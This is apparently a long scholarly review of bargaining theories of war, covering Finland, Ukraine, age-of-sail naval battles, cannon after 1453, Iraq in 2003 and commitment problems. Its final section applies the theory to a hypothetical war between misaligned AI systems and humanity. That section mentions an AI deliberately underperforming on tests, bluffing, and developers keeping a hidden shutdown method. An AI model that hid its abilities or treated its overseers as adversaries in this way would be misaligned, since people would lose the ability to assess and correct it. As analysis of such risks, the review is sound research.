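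Russia's main error was about capability, since its plan depended on the Ukrainian army collapsing. Debs uses the Western forecasts to argue that Putin need not have been irrational to expect this. They also suggest that the error did not depend on a secret that Ukraine was keeping from Russia, because outside observers with no reason to favour Russia made the same mistake. As in Finland, the difficulty of predicting how an army will fight may explain more than private information does. (The five-to-one ratio also leaves out American and NATO support for Ukraine, so the failure at Kyiv is better evidence of a misjudged Ukrainian army than the length of the war is.)

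Ukraine misjudged Russia's resolve. Its leaders hoped heavy casualties would lead Russia to offer concessions. After Ukraine's counter-offensive stalled in 2023, its commander, General Valery Zaluzhny, admitted that this had been his mistake. He estimated that at least 150,000 Russians had died and said, "In any other country such casualties would have stopped the war." Russia was still fighting when Debs wrote in April 2024.

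## Tests against historical data

Finland in 1939 and Ukraine in 2022 are useful illustrations, but examples of wars alone cannot show that disagreement about strength causes war, because governments may disagree just as much in crises that end peacefully. A test has to compare crises that led to war with crises that did not, which requires finding out what leaders believed in each.

Leaders' beliefs are hard to recover. According to the theory, leaders have reasons to misstate what they think, so their public statements are poor evidence. Archives help, but Lindsey (2016) points out in *Essays on Information and Conflict* that historians have studied the German leadership of 1914 for nearly a century and still disagree about whether it expected a quick victory on the Western Front. Records are usually thinner for crises that ended without a war.

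### Why the outbreak of war is hard to predict

Better archives would not solve the whole problem. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that if private information causes wars, their outbreak must be partly unpredictable. Suppose scholars found a visible sign that a crisis was about to end in war. The governments involved could see it too, and the side making the offer would adjust its terms until the sign no longer predicted anything. What both sides know affects the terms of the settlement, and only what at least one of them does not know can cause a war. (The "error term" of the title is the part of an outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained.)

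Gartzke compares this to a poker game in which each player always holds the same cards. The players would soon learn each other's hands, and the losers would stop betting. He sets aside commitment problems and indivisible goods, which he thinks explain few wars.

Gartzke also predicts that about half of the crises in which both sides are uncertain and willing to fight will end in war. He takes Fearon's $100 example, in which war costs A $20, and changes only B's cost, making it equally likely to be any amount from zero to some maximum. He has A demand the most that a B with the average cost would accept, so B fights half the time.

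This part of the argument does not seem right, because A can do better. If B's cost could be anything up to $50, the average B would accept a demand of $75, which is worth $52.50 to A after allowing for the risk of war. A demand of $65 is worth $54.50 and carries only a 30% risk. If B's cost could be at most $20, A would do best to demand $50, which every B would accept. The risk of war therefore varies between crises, and an outsider who knew the likely costs could predict some of that variation. Gartzke's more general point still holds, because even A cannot tell whether the B it faces will refuse.

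The point matters most for case studies. Even a correctly identified condition for war will also be present in crises that end peacefully, so a single peaceful case does not refute the explanation, and a single war does little to confirm it. Gartzke concludes that researchers need large samples that include peace as well as war. He also warns against hindsight, because a scholar who knows that a state fought may infer that it must have had strong resolve.

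He does allow that some tests are possible. Researchers may now know something that one of the governments did not know at the time, or they may be able to compare pairs of states that differ in how uncertain they are about each other. Later studies have tried both approaches, and Lindsey found a test that does not require measuring beliefs.

### Battles that either fleet could have avoided

Lindsey studied naval battles in the age of sail. An admiral who disliked the odds could usually sail away and lost little by doing so, because the sea he left had no value. Governments generally wanted their admirals to avoid bad odds. English instructions first issued in 1650 told commanders not to engage a larger fleet unless they saw they had some advantage.

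The Battle of Beachy Head in 1690 was an exception. The Earl of Torrington's 56 English and Dutch ships faced 75 French ones, and his council of war voted unanimously to avoid a fight. The government feared unrest at home if the navy held back, so the Queen ordered him to fight whatever the odds. He lost badly, and a court martial acquitted him.

Each admiral could see roughly how many guns the other side had, but he knew more than that about his own fleet. If the fleet with fewer guns chose to fight anyway, it probably had some hidden advantage. The number of guns should therefore be a poor guide to who won when both sides chose to fight. It should be a much better guide when one fleet could not escape, because that fleet had to fight whether or not it had a hidden advantage.

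For example, suppose that in Lindsey's model fleet A has an apparent strength of 60 and fleet B has 40, that a fleet loses nothing by retreating, and that a battle inflicts a loss equivalent to 10 on each side. Each admiral fights if his fleet's true strength exceeds the other's apparent strength by more than 10. So A fights if its true strength is above 50, but B fights only if its own is above 70. Lindsey assumes that great strength is possible but increasingly rare. Under that assumption, the average true strength among fleets that choose to fight is 110 for both A and B, so A's visible advantage disappears.

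The exact tie depends on the assumption about how likely each level of strength is. If every strength from zero to twice the apparent figure were equally likely, the averages would be 85 and 75, and half of A's visible advantage would remain. It is therefore safer to predict that visible strength matters less, rather than not at all, in battles that both sides chose.

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem assumes that either side can be sure of avoiding a fight, but a fleet that fled might be caught. An admiral whose fleet looked stronger therefore had a reason to seek battle, hoping to catch a weak opponent as it fled, even though an opponent that stayed to fight would probably be strong.

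Lindsey collected 92 battles that the British navy fought between 1650 and 1833 with at least four ships on each side. In 34 of them, both fleets chose to fight. In 20, one fleet fled and the other caught it. In the remaining 38, at least one fleet could not reasonably leave, usually because the enemy had trapped it or because it was protecting a convoy. He measured visible strength by the number of guns where he could, and otherwise by the number of ships. He measured the outcome by the share of the enemy's ships that each side sank or captured.

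| Type of battle | Number of battles | Effect of having 60% of the guns instead of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fleet could not leave, or fled and was caught | 58 | Takes about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's ships |
| Both fleets chose to fight | 34 | Takes about 1 percentage point more |

The difference remains when Lindsey allows British guns to be more effective than those of other navies. Poor records of gun numbers probably don't explain it, because the same kind of records predict the outcomes of the other 58 battles well. Admirals also seem to have judged their chances sensibly. When only one side could avoid battle, or when one side chased the other, the side with the choice took an average of 45% of its opponent's ships, after subtracting its own losses.

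This result helps to distinguish private information from overconfidence, which most tests can't do. If admirals with fewer guns had fought out of overconfidence, the fleets with more guns should have consistently beaten them. They did not, which suggests that the fleets with fewer guns often had advantages that a count of guns does not measure.

But the estimate for battles that both sides chose is imprecise. Lindsey's standard errors imply that the true effect in the last row of the table could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 9. There is good evidence that visible strength mattered less in these battles, but not that it had no effect. The abstract of the published version, which Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* reproduces, more cautiously calls visible strength "substantially less predictive".

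The admirals also had no way to bargain and could only fight or leave. Lindsey knows of no case in which a weaker fleet gave up a few ships so that the rest could go free, and nobody could have enforced such a deal. His study shows that both sides may fight because each has private grounds for confidence, but it does not show that such confidence prevents governments from reaching a settlement when they have months to negotiate. Most of the battles took place in wars that had already begun, so they provide little evidence about why those wars started.

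### Secret allies and secret mobilisation

Secret alliances are useful evidence because historians can later learn about an ally that the opponent did not know about at the time. Suppose A would win a war 50% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a secret ally. B doesn't know about the ally and puts its own chance of winning at 50%, so the two estimates add up to 120%. No settlement can satisfy both if their combined losses from fighting would be less than 20% of the value at stake. If B suspects a one in four chance that A has an ally, its estimate falls to 45%, but the two estimates still add up to 115%.

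Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub tested this idea in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). Lindsey reports that they found a positive correlation between secret alliances and war, as the theory predicts. He also describes a 2004 study by Brian Lai, which found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilised secretly.

Both studies test the theory more directly than most, because they measure something that should make the two sides' estimates diverge. But states choose whether to keep an alliance secret. A government that already plans to attack has good reason to look for allies and hide them, and the plan would then explain both the secrecy and the war. Lindsey adds that secret alliances and mobilisation may lead to war in other ways. A secret ally might also make its partner overconfident, so the correlation does not show that the partner's optimism was rational.

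### Cannon and the fall of Constantinople

Tchaouchev looks for a source of disagreement that governments did not choose. He argues that a new weapon can cause war because armies acquire it before anyone knows how well it works in battle. Each has to make its own judgement, and their judgements can differ for several reasons:

- Tests are difficult to design, and a country that lacks the right engineers may wrongly conclude that a weapon is useless.
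- Armies work out different ways to use the same weapon. French officers in the 1930s knew about German tanks, but expected them to move slowly because France's own tanks supported the infantry.
- Branches of the armed forces promote weapons that increase their budgets and disparage those that threaten them, as cavalry officers did with motor vehicles.

When an army uses the weapon in a war, other governments can see the results. Scholars call such a battle a demonstration point. It gives all governments the same evidence, which should bring their estimates of relative strength closer together and make settlements easier to reach.

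Cannon appeared in Europe by 1326, but for about a century they were no better than catapults at attacking walls. In the 1420s and 1430s, better gunpowder and longer barrels made them much more powerful. Some rulers noticed, but many commanders still thought good walls were safe. The writer Christine de Pizan estimated that an attacker would need 248 cannon to take a well-defended castle or city, roughly as many as the kingdom of France had in the 1450s.

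In the spring of 1453 the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed II, besieged Constantinople, whose land walls no army had breached in a thousand years. His army used its guns better than western European armies did, though the guns were no more advanced. It fired three or more guns at the same point and had enough ammunition to keep the defenders from repairing the damage. The city fell after 53 days.

News of the siege spread through refugees, eyewitnesses and some of the first printed books. Philip the Good, Duke of Burgundy, responded by adding hundreds of gunners to a planned campaign. Besiegers also began to use cannon in negotiations. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the besieging commander lined up his guns in view of the garrison and threatened to execute one of its members for each shot he had to fire at the wall.

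Tchaouchev expected fewer sieges once both sides knew what cannon could do, because defenders would be more willing to surrender on terms. To test this, he collected data on 357 sieges in western and central Europe from 1443 to 1463, each recorded in at least two sources. He counted them by diocese, a bishop's territory, because reliable maps of those boundaries survive.

Detailed news took longer to reach distant places. He estimated the delay by the cost of travelling from Constantinople, treating sea travel as much cheaper than land travel. He then compared how the number of sieges changed after 1453 in nearer and more distant dioceses, a method called difference-in-differences. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opens between them should be due to the news.

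His main result is that a diocese whose travel cost to Constantinople was one standard deviation lower, a typical difference, had about 0.9 fewer sieges in the first five years and 0.97 fewer in the first ten. Almost all of the difference arose in the first five years, which fits the idea that distant places eventually learned the same thing.

The size of the effect depends heavily on what the model controls for. The simplest version removes lasting differences between dioceses and changes that affected all of Europe in a given year. The full version also compares only dioceses that belonged to the same state, and allows for differences in towns, castles and trade routes. Tchaouchev's coefficients imply these reductions for a diocese one standard deviation closer:

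| Period after the fall | Simplest version | Full version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five years | About 53% fewer sieges | About 94% fewer |
| Ten years | About 50% fewer sieges | About 80% fewer |

The ten-year result in the full version is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% more sieges to 97% fewer. The estimates also come only from dioceses that had at least one siege in the period (131 of more than 600 for the longer comparison), so they do not show that an average place in Europe avoided a siege because of the news.

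Another weakness is that nearer and more distant dioceses may already have been moving in opposite directions before 1453. A year-by-year test finds little sign of this, but the graph of the two groups leaves some doubt. The timing also fits imperfectly, because Greek refugees had reached England by 1455 but the gap lasted until about 1458. Slow travel doesn't easily explain those extra years, though commanders may have needed them to absorb the lesson.

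Tchaouchev considers rival explanations. States near the Ottomans might have stopped fighting each other to unite against them, but three popes tried and failed to organise a crusade, and the number of wars did not fall more in places closer to Constantinople. The Hundred Years' War between England and France also ended in 1453, but leaving both countries out does not change his conclusions.

A harder problem is that France had used artillery with great success against the English in Normandy and Gascony between 1449 and 1453. If commanders learned from watching sieges, they should have learned from these campaigns too. Yet he finds no effect of being close to Normandy, and weak evidence of more sieges close to Gascony. He replies that the walls there were less impressive, and that the English had taken several of the same places a generation earlier without much help from cannon. This may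 be right, but the theory is harder to test if only some demonstrations count.

The finding that wars did not decline removes one difficulty but creates another. Tchaouchev suggests that defenders who knew their walls would not hold went out to fight the attackers in the field, where cannon were less useful. If so, better information about cannon changed how people fought without necessarily helping them avoid it. To show that disagreement about strength causes war, he would need to find fewer violent disputes overall.

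He also gives two reasons why the siege might have made settlements easier. Attackers and defenders may have come to agree about what cannon could do. Cannon may also have given attackers such a large advantage that the defenders' secrets stopped mattering, since an extra month of food is of little use if the walls fall in a day. Only the first reason involves the two sides' estimates moving closer together, and the number of sieges can't show which of the two happened.

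The evidence counts more strongly against the view that war becomes more common whenever attacking becomes easier. The siege of Constantinople showed that attackers with cannon had a large advantage, yet sieges became less frequent. When both sides recognise such an advantage, the weaker side may surrender instead of fighting.

### Uncertainty across many countries

Other researchers use statistics on many pairs of states over long periods. They can rarely measure disagreement, so they look for visible conditions that should make states more uncertain about who would win. According to Lindsey's survey of this work, William Reed found in 2003 that war was more likely between states of similar strength. Reed used similar strength as a sign of uncertainty, reasoning that hidden advantages matter most when the visible ones are balanced.

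Reed's result matches the theory's prediction, but it cannot show that uncertainty was the cause. Equality may be related to war for other reasons, since a large enough advantage prevents war whatever the two sides know about each other.

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, reached the opposite conclusion, that greater uncertainty, on a new measure they built, goes with a lower chance of war. They consider common measures, such as the relative strength of two states, imprecise, and theirs takes account of the wider distribution of power. A war between two states may draw in others, as the Chicago Policy Review explains in its summary, so the strength of the two alone is a poor guide to how uncertain the result would be.

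This seems to conflict with their own finding about secret alliances, but the two studies measure different things. A secret alliance makes the two sides disagree about their relative strength, while uncertainty about what the rest of the world would do may affect both sides equally and just make them cautious. A measure that doesn't separate these effects could therefore be linked to either more war or less.

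The same distinction matters for changes of government abroad. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that when politics changes inside a rival's ally, leaders are more likely to form inconsistent estimates and therefore to fight. The change affects what everyone knows about the ally, but it matters for the theory only if the rival understands the ally's new leaders better than the rival's opponent does.

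*Uncertainty and International Conflict* estimates uncertainty from the pattern of conflict itself instead of relying on a single stand-in such as equal strength. It models the start of a conflict as the product of two hidden processes, one that creates information problems and another that creates commitment problems. But the data show only whether a conflict began, not which process caused it, so the estimates depend on the statistical assumptions used to separate the two.

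Measuring leaders' certainty would not be enough either, because Schub expects false certainty to have a different effect from well-founded certainty. A researcher would also have to know how good the leaders' evidence was.

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides what each player knows. In 2015, for example, Kai Quek studied games meant to represent war. Lindsey doubts that people playing for small sums behave like leaders whose decisions could kill thousands. He also notes that small changes in the rules of a bargaining game can greatly change what rational players should do. And when an experimenter gives players their information, the experiment can't show how governments come to hold conflicting beliefs.

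### When ignorance is a choice

Governments decide how much to spy, test their weapons and question their own assumptions. If they make these decisions with a possible war in mind, a correlation between uncertainty and war is hard to interpret.

In another chapter of his dissertation, Lindsey models an attacker that may prefer to remain ignorant. In his example, there is a 50% chance that a war would be terrible for both sides, a 30% chance that the attacker would do well, and a 20% chance that the defender would. The defender knows which is true. The attacker can find out before it makes a threat, and the defender can see whether it has. For the attacker, a concession is worth 1, backing down is worth 0, a war in which it does well is worth 0.5, and a war in which the defender does well is worth −0.5.

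An informed attacker gets a concession only if it would do well in a war. Otherwise the defender knows the attacker would back down, so a threat would achieve nothing. Being informed is therefore worth 0.3 on average, and there is no war.

The defender gives way because an ignorant attacker might blunder into a terrible war. In one equilibrium, the attacker's payoff is 0.6 if it is ignorant, twice what it gets if it is informed. But the defender resists 40% of the time, and the attacker must then sometimes fight, or its threats would stop working. Lindsey applies the idea to American decisions before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, including decisions about how many troops the war would need and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

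In this example ignorance does lead to war, but simply comparing how often ignorant and informed attackers fight would not measure its effect. Lindsey finds that staying ignorant is attractive only when the chance of meeting a defender who would do well is low enough. Attackers that stay ignorant therefore face different opponents from those that investigate, which would account for some of the difference.

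The relationship between ignorance and war can also change direction as learning becomes more costly. In the model of secret learning by Gibilisco and colleagues, war is most likely when learning is moderately costly. Researchers who compared states in that position with states that can learn at little cost would conclude that ignorance causes war. If they instead used states that cannot afford to learn as the comparison, they would conclude that ignorance prevents it.

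Tchaouchev's design is less exposed to this problem than the others, because rulers could not choose how far their towns were from Constantinople. They could still choose how much attention to pay to the news, but distance affected how soon it reached them.

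## What fighting reveals and which wars disagreement does not explain

Rulers far from Constantinople could learn about cannon from the siege there. The two sides in a war also learn about each other from their own battles and from the offers each makes and refuses during the fighting. If they went to war because they disagreed about relative strength, this evidence should bring their estimates closer until they can agree on a deal.

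### What one battle can teach

In the ultimatum example, D wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. S thinks that either is equally likely, and it gambles on a low offer unless it thinks the chance that D is strong is above 0.6. Suppose the two sides fight a battle that does not end the war, and that the odds in the battle are the same as in the war. If D wins, Bayes' rule gives S's new belief that D is strong:

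(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 = 0.64.

S now makes the high offer and D accepts it, so a single lost battle is enough to end the war.

A refused offer is evidence too. Suppose a strong D always refuses the low offer, and a weak D refuses it half the time in order to look strong. If the rest of the war would still cost each side 0.1, S reacts like this:

| What S has seen | S's belief that D is strong | S's estimate of its own chance | What S offers next |
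| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| D wins a battle | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.6 |
| S wins a battle | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| D refuses the low offer | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| D refuses, then S wins a battle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.3 |

Battles are a noisy source of information. If D is strong but loses the first battle, S grows more confident, and the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances rises from 1.15 to 1.2. As in Fey's example of good and bad news, such evidence can raise the risk of war for a time, though it lowers the risk in the very long run. Even if D won seven of ten battles, S would be only 86% sure that D was strong.

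R. Harrison Wagner argued in 2000 that fighting reveals things that bargaining alone cannot. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, thinks Wagner overstated this, because a side's behaviour in negotiations can reveal more than its battles do. In his model, S doesn't know whether its opponent D is weak, moderately strong or very strong. Either side can make offers, and they fight a battle after each refusal. If both are patient enough, S's first offer satisfies only a weak D. After one battle, a moderately strong D makes a counter-offer that S accepts, while a very strong D deliberately asks for more than S will accept. After a second battle, S offers enough to satisfy any D. A very strong D therefore has to fight two battles to prove its strength, while a weak D gets better terms than it would if S knew it was weak.

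Slantchev concludes that a war can end once the two sides agree on the odds, even if neither expects to be defeated. He admits that offers reveal so much in his model partly because a side that refuses an offer must make a counteroffer. Real governments often refuse to negotiate until the fighting has stopped, perhaps because they would reveal too much by negotiating.

### Wars that outlast the disagreement

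If the two sides learn this quickly from fighting, long wars are hard to explain. Powell considers this a major weakness of explanations based on private information. The 78 wars fought between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. But of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon, who collected the civil war figures, observed in 2004 that after a few years the fighters in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve.

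The problem is worst when only resolve is uncertain. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) models a government that makes repeated offers to a rebel group while they fight. If the government is unsure only about the rebels' costs, it cannot stop itself from making a better offer soon after a refusal. The rebels know this and wait, so the government quickly gives up trying to find out how little they would accept. In one example, the war lasts at most three months with monthly offers and at most three days with daily offers. Powell (2004) had reached a similar result, and also found that the sides may have to fight at least one battle when military strength is uncertain.

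Powell's second objection is that learning sometimes brings war closer. In the spring of 1938, a senior British official thought Hitler might want only Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to find out. By August 1939 the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Britain went to war after becoming more certain about its opponent. In the standard model, it would instead have used this knowledge to make an offer Germany would accept.

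Hitler was still uncertain whether Britain would fight. On 25 August he ordered an attack on Poland, then cancelled it within hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles and that Italy was not ready to fight. He attacked a week later, still hoping Britain would stay out. Powell accepts that Hitler would probably not have forced the crisis that year if he had known Britain would fight. But in the summer of 1940 Hitler launched an air offensive against Britain because it was standing firm. On this reading, uncertainty helps explain when the war began, but not why Britain and Germany fought.

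### When power is about to shift

Powell's alternative is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year. Both know that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize, and that A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 this year but will be 0.7 from next year on.

If B fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning the 0.8 that survives, which is worth 0.48 a year. If it waits, it can keep at most the whole prize this year and count on no more than 0.44 a year after that, because A could then get 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, by fighting. B therefore attacks now if it values next year's prize at about 93% or more of this year's. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split to this war, but A would demand more as soon as it was strong enough. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and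 Preventive War* explains, the rising side would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future power, but both sides know the guarantee would be worthless.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift is the increase in what the rising side could secure by fighting. The surplus is what would be left of the prize if each side received only what it could secure by fighting now. For very patient sides, the condition becomes

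Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys, which is also the two sides' combined cost of war. In the example the left-hand side is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, and the right-hand side is 0.2. If A's chance rose only to 0.6, the left-hand side would be 0.16 and B would do better to wait. With d at 0.2, the shift has to be more than 25 percentage points.

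A war can also happen without any shift in power, if keeping the peace is a greater burden than fighting. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the United States could deter the Soviet Union. But he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship, and he wondered whether it had a duty to start the war at the best available moment. He was weighing a war against the cost of staying armed forever, which most bargaining models leave out.

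### Why a weak side will not admit it

Private information and commitment problems can also combine to prolong wars. Fearon and Jin find that when the rebels' military strength is uncertain, wars can last for years even if the government can make offers very quickly. They compare the government to a used-car buyer, who learns from the seller's quick agreement that the car is probably bad. The government may prefer to keep fighting and crush weak rebels rather than give them an offer large enough to satisfy strong ones, so it raises its offers slowly.

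In one of their cases, the rebels cannot overthrow the government. Weak rebels will collapse after three years on average, and the government can never defeat strong ones. Fighting wastes a tenth of what is in dispute while it lasts, and the government is initially 75% sure that the rebels are weak. Even with a new offer every week, wars in this case last three years on average and can last eight and a half.

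This assumes that the government must honour any deal that the rebels accept. Without a court to enforce the deal, it can go back to war. Weak rebels who accept less than strong ones would demand have shown that they are weak, and the government can then insist on harsher terms. They therefore refuse every such offer and hope to survive until the government gives up trying to beat them. (In Debs's two-period model the weak side could make up for a broken promise by asking for more at the start, but here the government can go back on the deal before paying anything.)

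The government then learns only from the rebels' survival. The formula in *Armed Conflict Bargaining* implies that in the same case the war could last up to about 13 years. By then the government would see only a 3% chance that the rebels were weak, and it would offer what strong rebels require. The 13-year limit applies if rebels who reveal their weakness get the worst terms they would accept. If they could still get the best terms the government would accept rather than fight, the limit would be about nine years.

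Fearon and Jin argue that other explanations fit some of the evidence less well. If the only problem were a coming shift in power, the sides should fight until one of them is defeated, but many wars end in negotiated settlements. If the only problem were overconfidence, the sides should adjust their demands as they learn from the fighting. Yet Dan Reiter's study of 22 key decisions in six major wars found that leaders often kept or even increased their demands after serious defeats. One of the main reasons he gives is that leaders feared a concession would look like weakness.

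In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjostrom (2026) also find that private information about strength can make a long war unavoidable, because a strong side has to fight long enough to prove that it deserves a large share. The objection about long wars is therefore less damaging to explanations based on strength than to those based on resolve, but it still counts against them. After five years in the example above, the government still thinks there is a 36% chance that the rebels are weak, which fits poorly with Fearon's observation that fighters usually understand each other by then. Fearon and Jin suspect that many of the longest civil wars continue because neither side can trust the other to share power.

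### Arming in secret

In Powell's example, A grows stronger whatever B does, as it might through economic growth or fast growth in AI capability. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in 2014 that most large and rapid shifts in power come instead from a decision to arm. If the other side can see this decision, it can keep the peace by threatening to attack anyone who arms. The danger comes from arms programmes that the other side might not detect in time.

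A simple game without bargaining illustrates their argument. D can start a secret weapons programme, which lowers its payoff by 0.2. If the programme succeeds, D takes 0.4 from S. S can prevent this by attacking first, but it loses 0.1 by doing so. If S could see the programme, S would attack whenever D started one, so D would not start one and there would be no war.

If S cannot see whether D is arming, neither side can be predictable, because D would arm if S never attacked and would not arm if S always did. In equilibrium D arms a quarter of the time and S attacks half the time, so three-quarters of the attacks hit a D that isn't arming. If attacking costs S only 0.05, D arms one time in eight, and seven-eighths of the attacks are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro's own model has the same surprising result, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that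 has no programme.

In this game, war requires both S's uncertainty and D's inability to make a believable promise. S would not attack if it knew that D wasn't arming, or if D could commit to not arming.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States justified the invasion mainly by claiming that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

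The war looks like a result of private information, because Iraq knew it had no such programme and the United States did not know this. Iraq's denials proved little, since a government with a secret programme would have denied it too. Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt. He later told an FBI interrogator that while he was keeping inspectors out, he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react.

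But the 2003 Iraq war also looks like a commitment problem. Even if Washington had known that Iraq had no weapons programme, Iraq could not have promised believably to stay disarmed after sanctions ended and the inspectors left. Debs describes a second problem, on the American side. If Saddam expected the United States to attack whether or not he cooperated, he had little reason to let the inspectors see everything. To separate these causes, we would need to know whether the United States would have invaded if it had been sure that Iraq was disarmed. The records of what American officials believed can't settle this, because the officials never faced that choice.

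David Lake argued in a 2010 article, "Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory", that bargaining theory does not adequately explain this war. In his view, both governments misjudged mainly because they deceived themselves and failed to revise their beliefs when they should have, rather than because rational leaders were keeping secrets from each other.

Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts that rational governments will sometimes attack states that aren't arming, so a mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons is not enough to show that American leaders were irrational. Lake's point that they failed to revise their beliefs is harder to answer. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

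How much this report should have mattered depends on how well Iraq could have hidden a programme. In the simple game, S attacks if it thinks the chance that D is arming is above 25%. Suppose S initially puts that chance at 75%. If inspectors would miss a real programme half the time, a report that they found nothing should lower S's estimate to 60%, and S still attacks. If they would miss it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to 23%, and S shouldn't attack. The invasion could therefore fit either account, depending on how reliable American leaders had reason to think the inspections were.

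Lake has not abandoned the theory, but Lake and Wan call the rationality of decision-makers its major challenge. They also note that many scholars now explain apparently irrational wars by the incentives of individual leaders.

### Wars that cannot stop partway

Fighting can correct a mistaken belief only if there is still something to negotiate after the first battle. In Slantchev's model the two sides fight over several military objectives, and in Fearon and Jin's the rebels may survive each round of fighting. If the first battle decides the war, S has only one chance to make an offer, as in the ultimatum model.

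An advantage to striking first can also cause a war, even if the two sides agree exactly about the odds. Suppose each side would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Attacking first is worth 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.52 of the prize, to either side, and no division can give both of them that much. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the choice in the same way.

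If they also disagree about who is stronger, a decisive first strike leaves them no time to find out. If the victim of a surprise attack can fight on, both sides can still learn and settle later, which is how most wars between states have ended. But if the winner of the first exchange takes everything, then by the time S learns that it underestimated D, it can no longer make a better offer.

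## Whether advanced AI makes relative strength harder to judge

If a war fought with advanced AI ended quickly, neither side would have time to correct its estimate of their relative strength by fighting, so they would have to agree on an estimate beforehand. How hard this would be depends on whether states or firms that hold AI face one another or AI systems face humans.

### AI systems against humans

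In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals that conflict with humans' goals, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. He thinks that much weaker systems would pose little risk and that much stronger ones would not need strategy to defeat humans. In his version of the model, war destroys a share of the prize instead of imposing a fixed loss on each side. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, no deal is acceptable to both sides if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%.

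Goldstein gives seven reasons why the winner would be unusually hard to predict:

- Many tests of AI count correct answers to questions, and nobody knows how to turn such a score into a chance of victory.
- The two sides might fight over information or control of the internet, and there have been few conflicts of that kind.
- AI systems have different weaknesses from humans. A biological weapon might do nothing to them.
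- Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, so there is no record to learn from.
- Training produces systems whose workings even their developers understand poorly.
- A system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising in a new situation.
- AI systems can make decisions far faster than humans, with unknown effects on the odds.

Goldstein accepts that two sides can find a war equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. Slantchev's formula for the gap between their estimates is (qA − qB)(pH − pL). If A is the AI side, the first factor is how far the two sides disagree about whether A is strong, and the second is how much A's strength would change its chance of winning. Most of Goldstein's seven reasons imply an increase in only the second factor.

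Suppose A would win with probability 0.9 if its attack on the internet worked and 0.1 if it failed. If A thinks the attack has a 60% chance of working and the humans think 40%, their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by 0.16. In a more familiar kind of war, the disputed weapon might raise A's chance of winning only from 0.45 to 0.55, and the same beliefs would produce a gap of 0.02. A new kind of war therefore makes small disagreements more dangerous, but it does not cause them.

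Poorly understood AI systems could cause disagreement about relative strength if a system knows more about itself than humans do. It might know what it plans to do, or that it deliberately did badly on a test. But a system may not understand its own workings better than its developers do. The developers may also have secrets, such as test results or a hidden way to shut it down. If neither side understands the system, that shared ignorance still leaves a range of settlements that both prefer to war.

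Goldstein adds three reasons to expect actual disagreement. One is that AI systems and humans may analyse the same evidence in different ways. This could produce conflicting estimates even if neither side had secrets, though by Fearon's standard at least one side would then be reasoning badly, unless they started from different priors. Different methods prevent a deal only when they lead the two sides to overrate their own chances. They could instead make both sides too pessimistic, which would make a deal easier.

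Human overconfidence would make disagreement about relative strength more likely. Goldstein notes that many people doubt AI systems could ever be full agents, and he expects some leaders to assume that they will always be docile. Such a leader would in effect put the human chance of winning at 1. If the AI side put its own chance at 0.3, the estimates would add up to 1.3 and no deal would be acceptable to both sides. This is his most direct argument that the two sides would disagree, but it depends on attitudes that may change now that AI systems work unaided for hours at a time.

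His last reason is bluffing, which he thinks would have more effect when everyone is so unsure what AI can do. But two sides with the same evidence would have nothing to bluff about.

Goldstein proposes reducing these risks through better tests of abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work, war games, and AI that analyses evidence as humans do. Tests would bring the two sides' estimates closer together only if both sides saw the results. If humans kept the results to themselves, they would have more private information than before.

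### What rivals can see of each other's AI

States and firms already know a good deal about one another's AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can track many of the chips that go into them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

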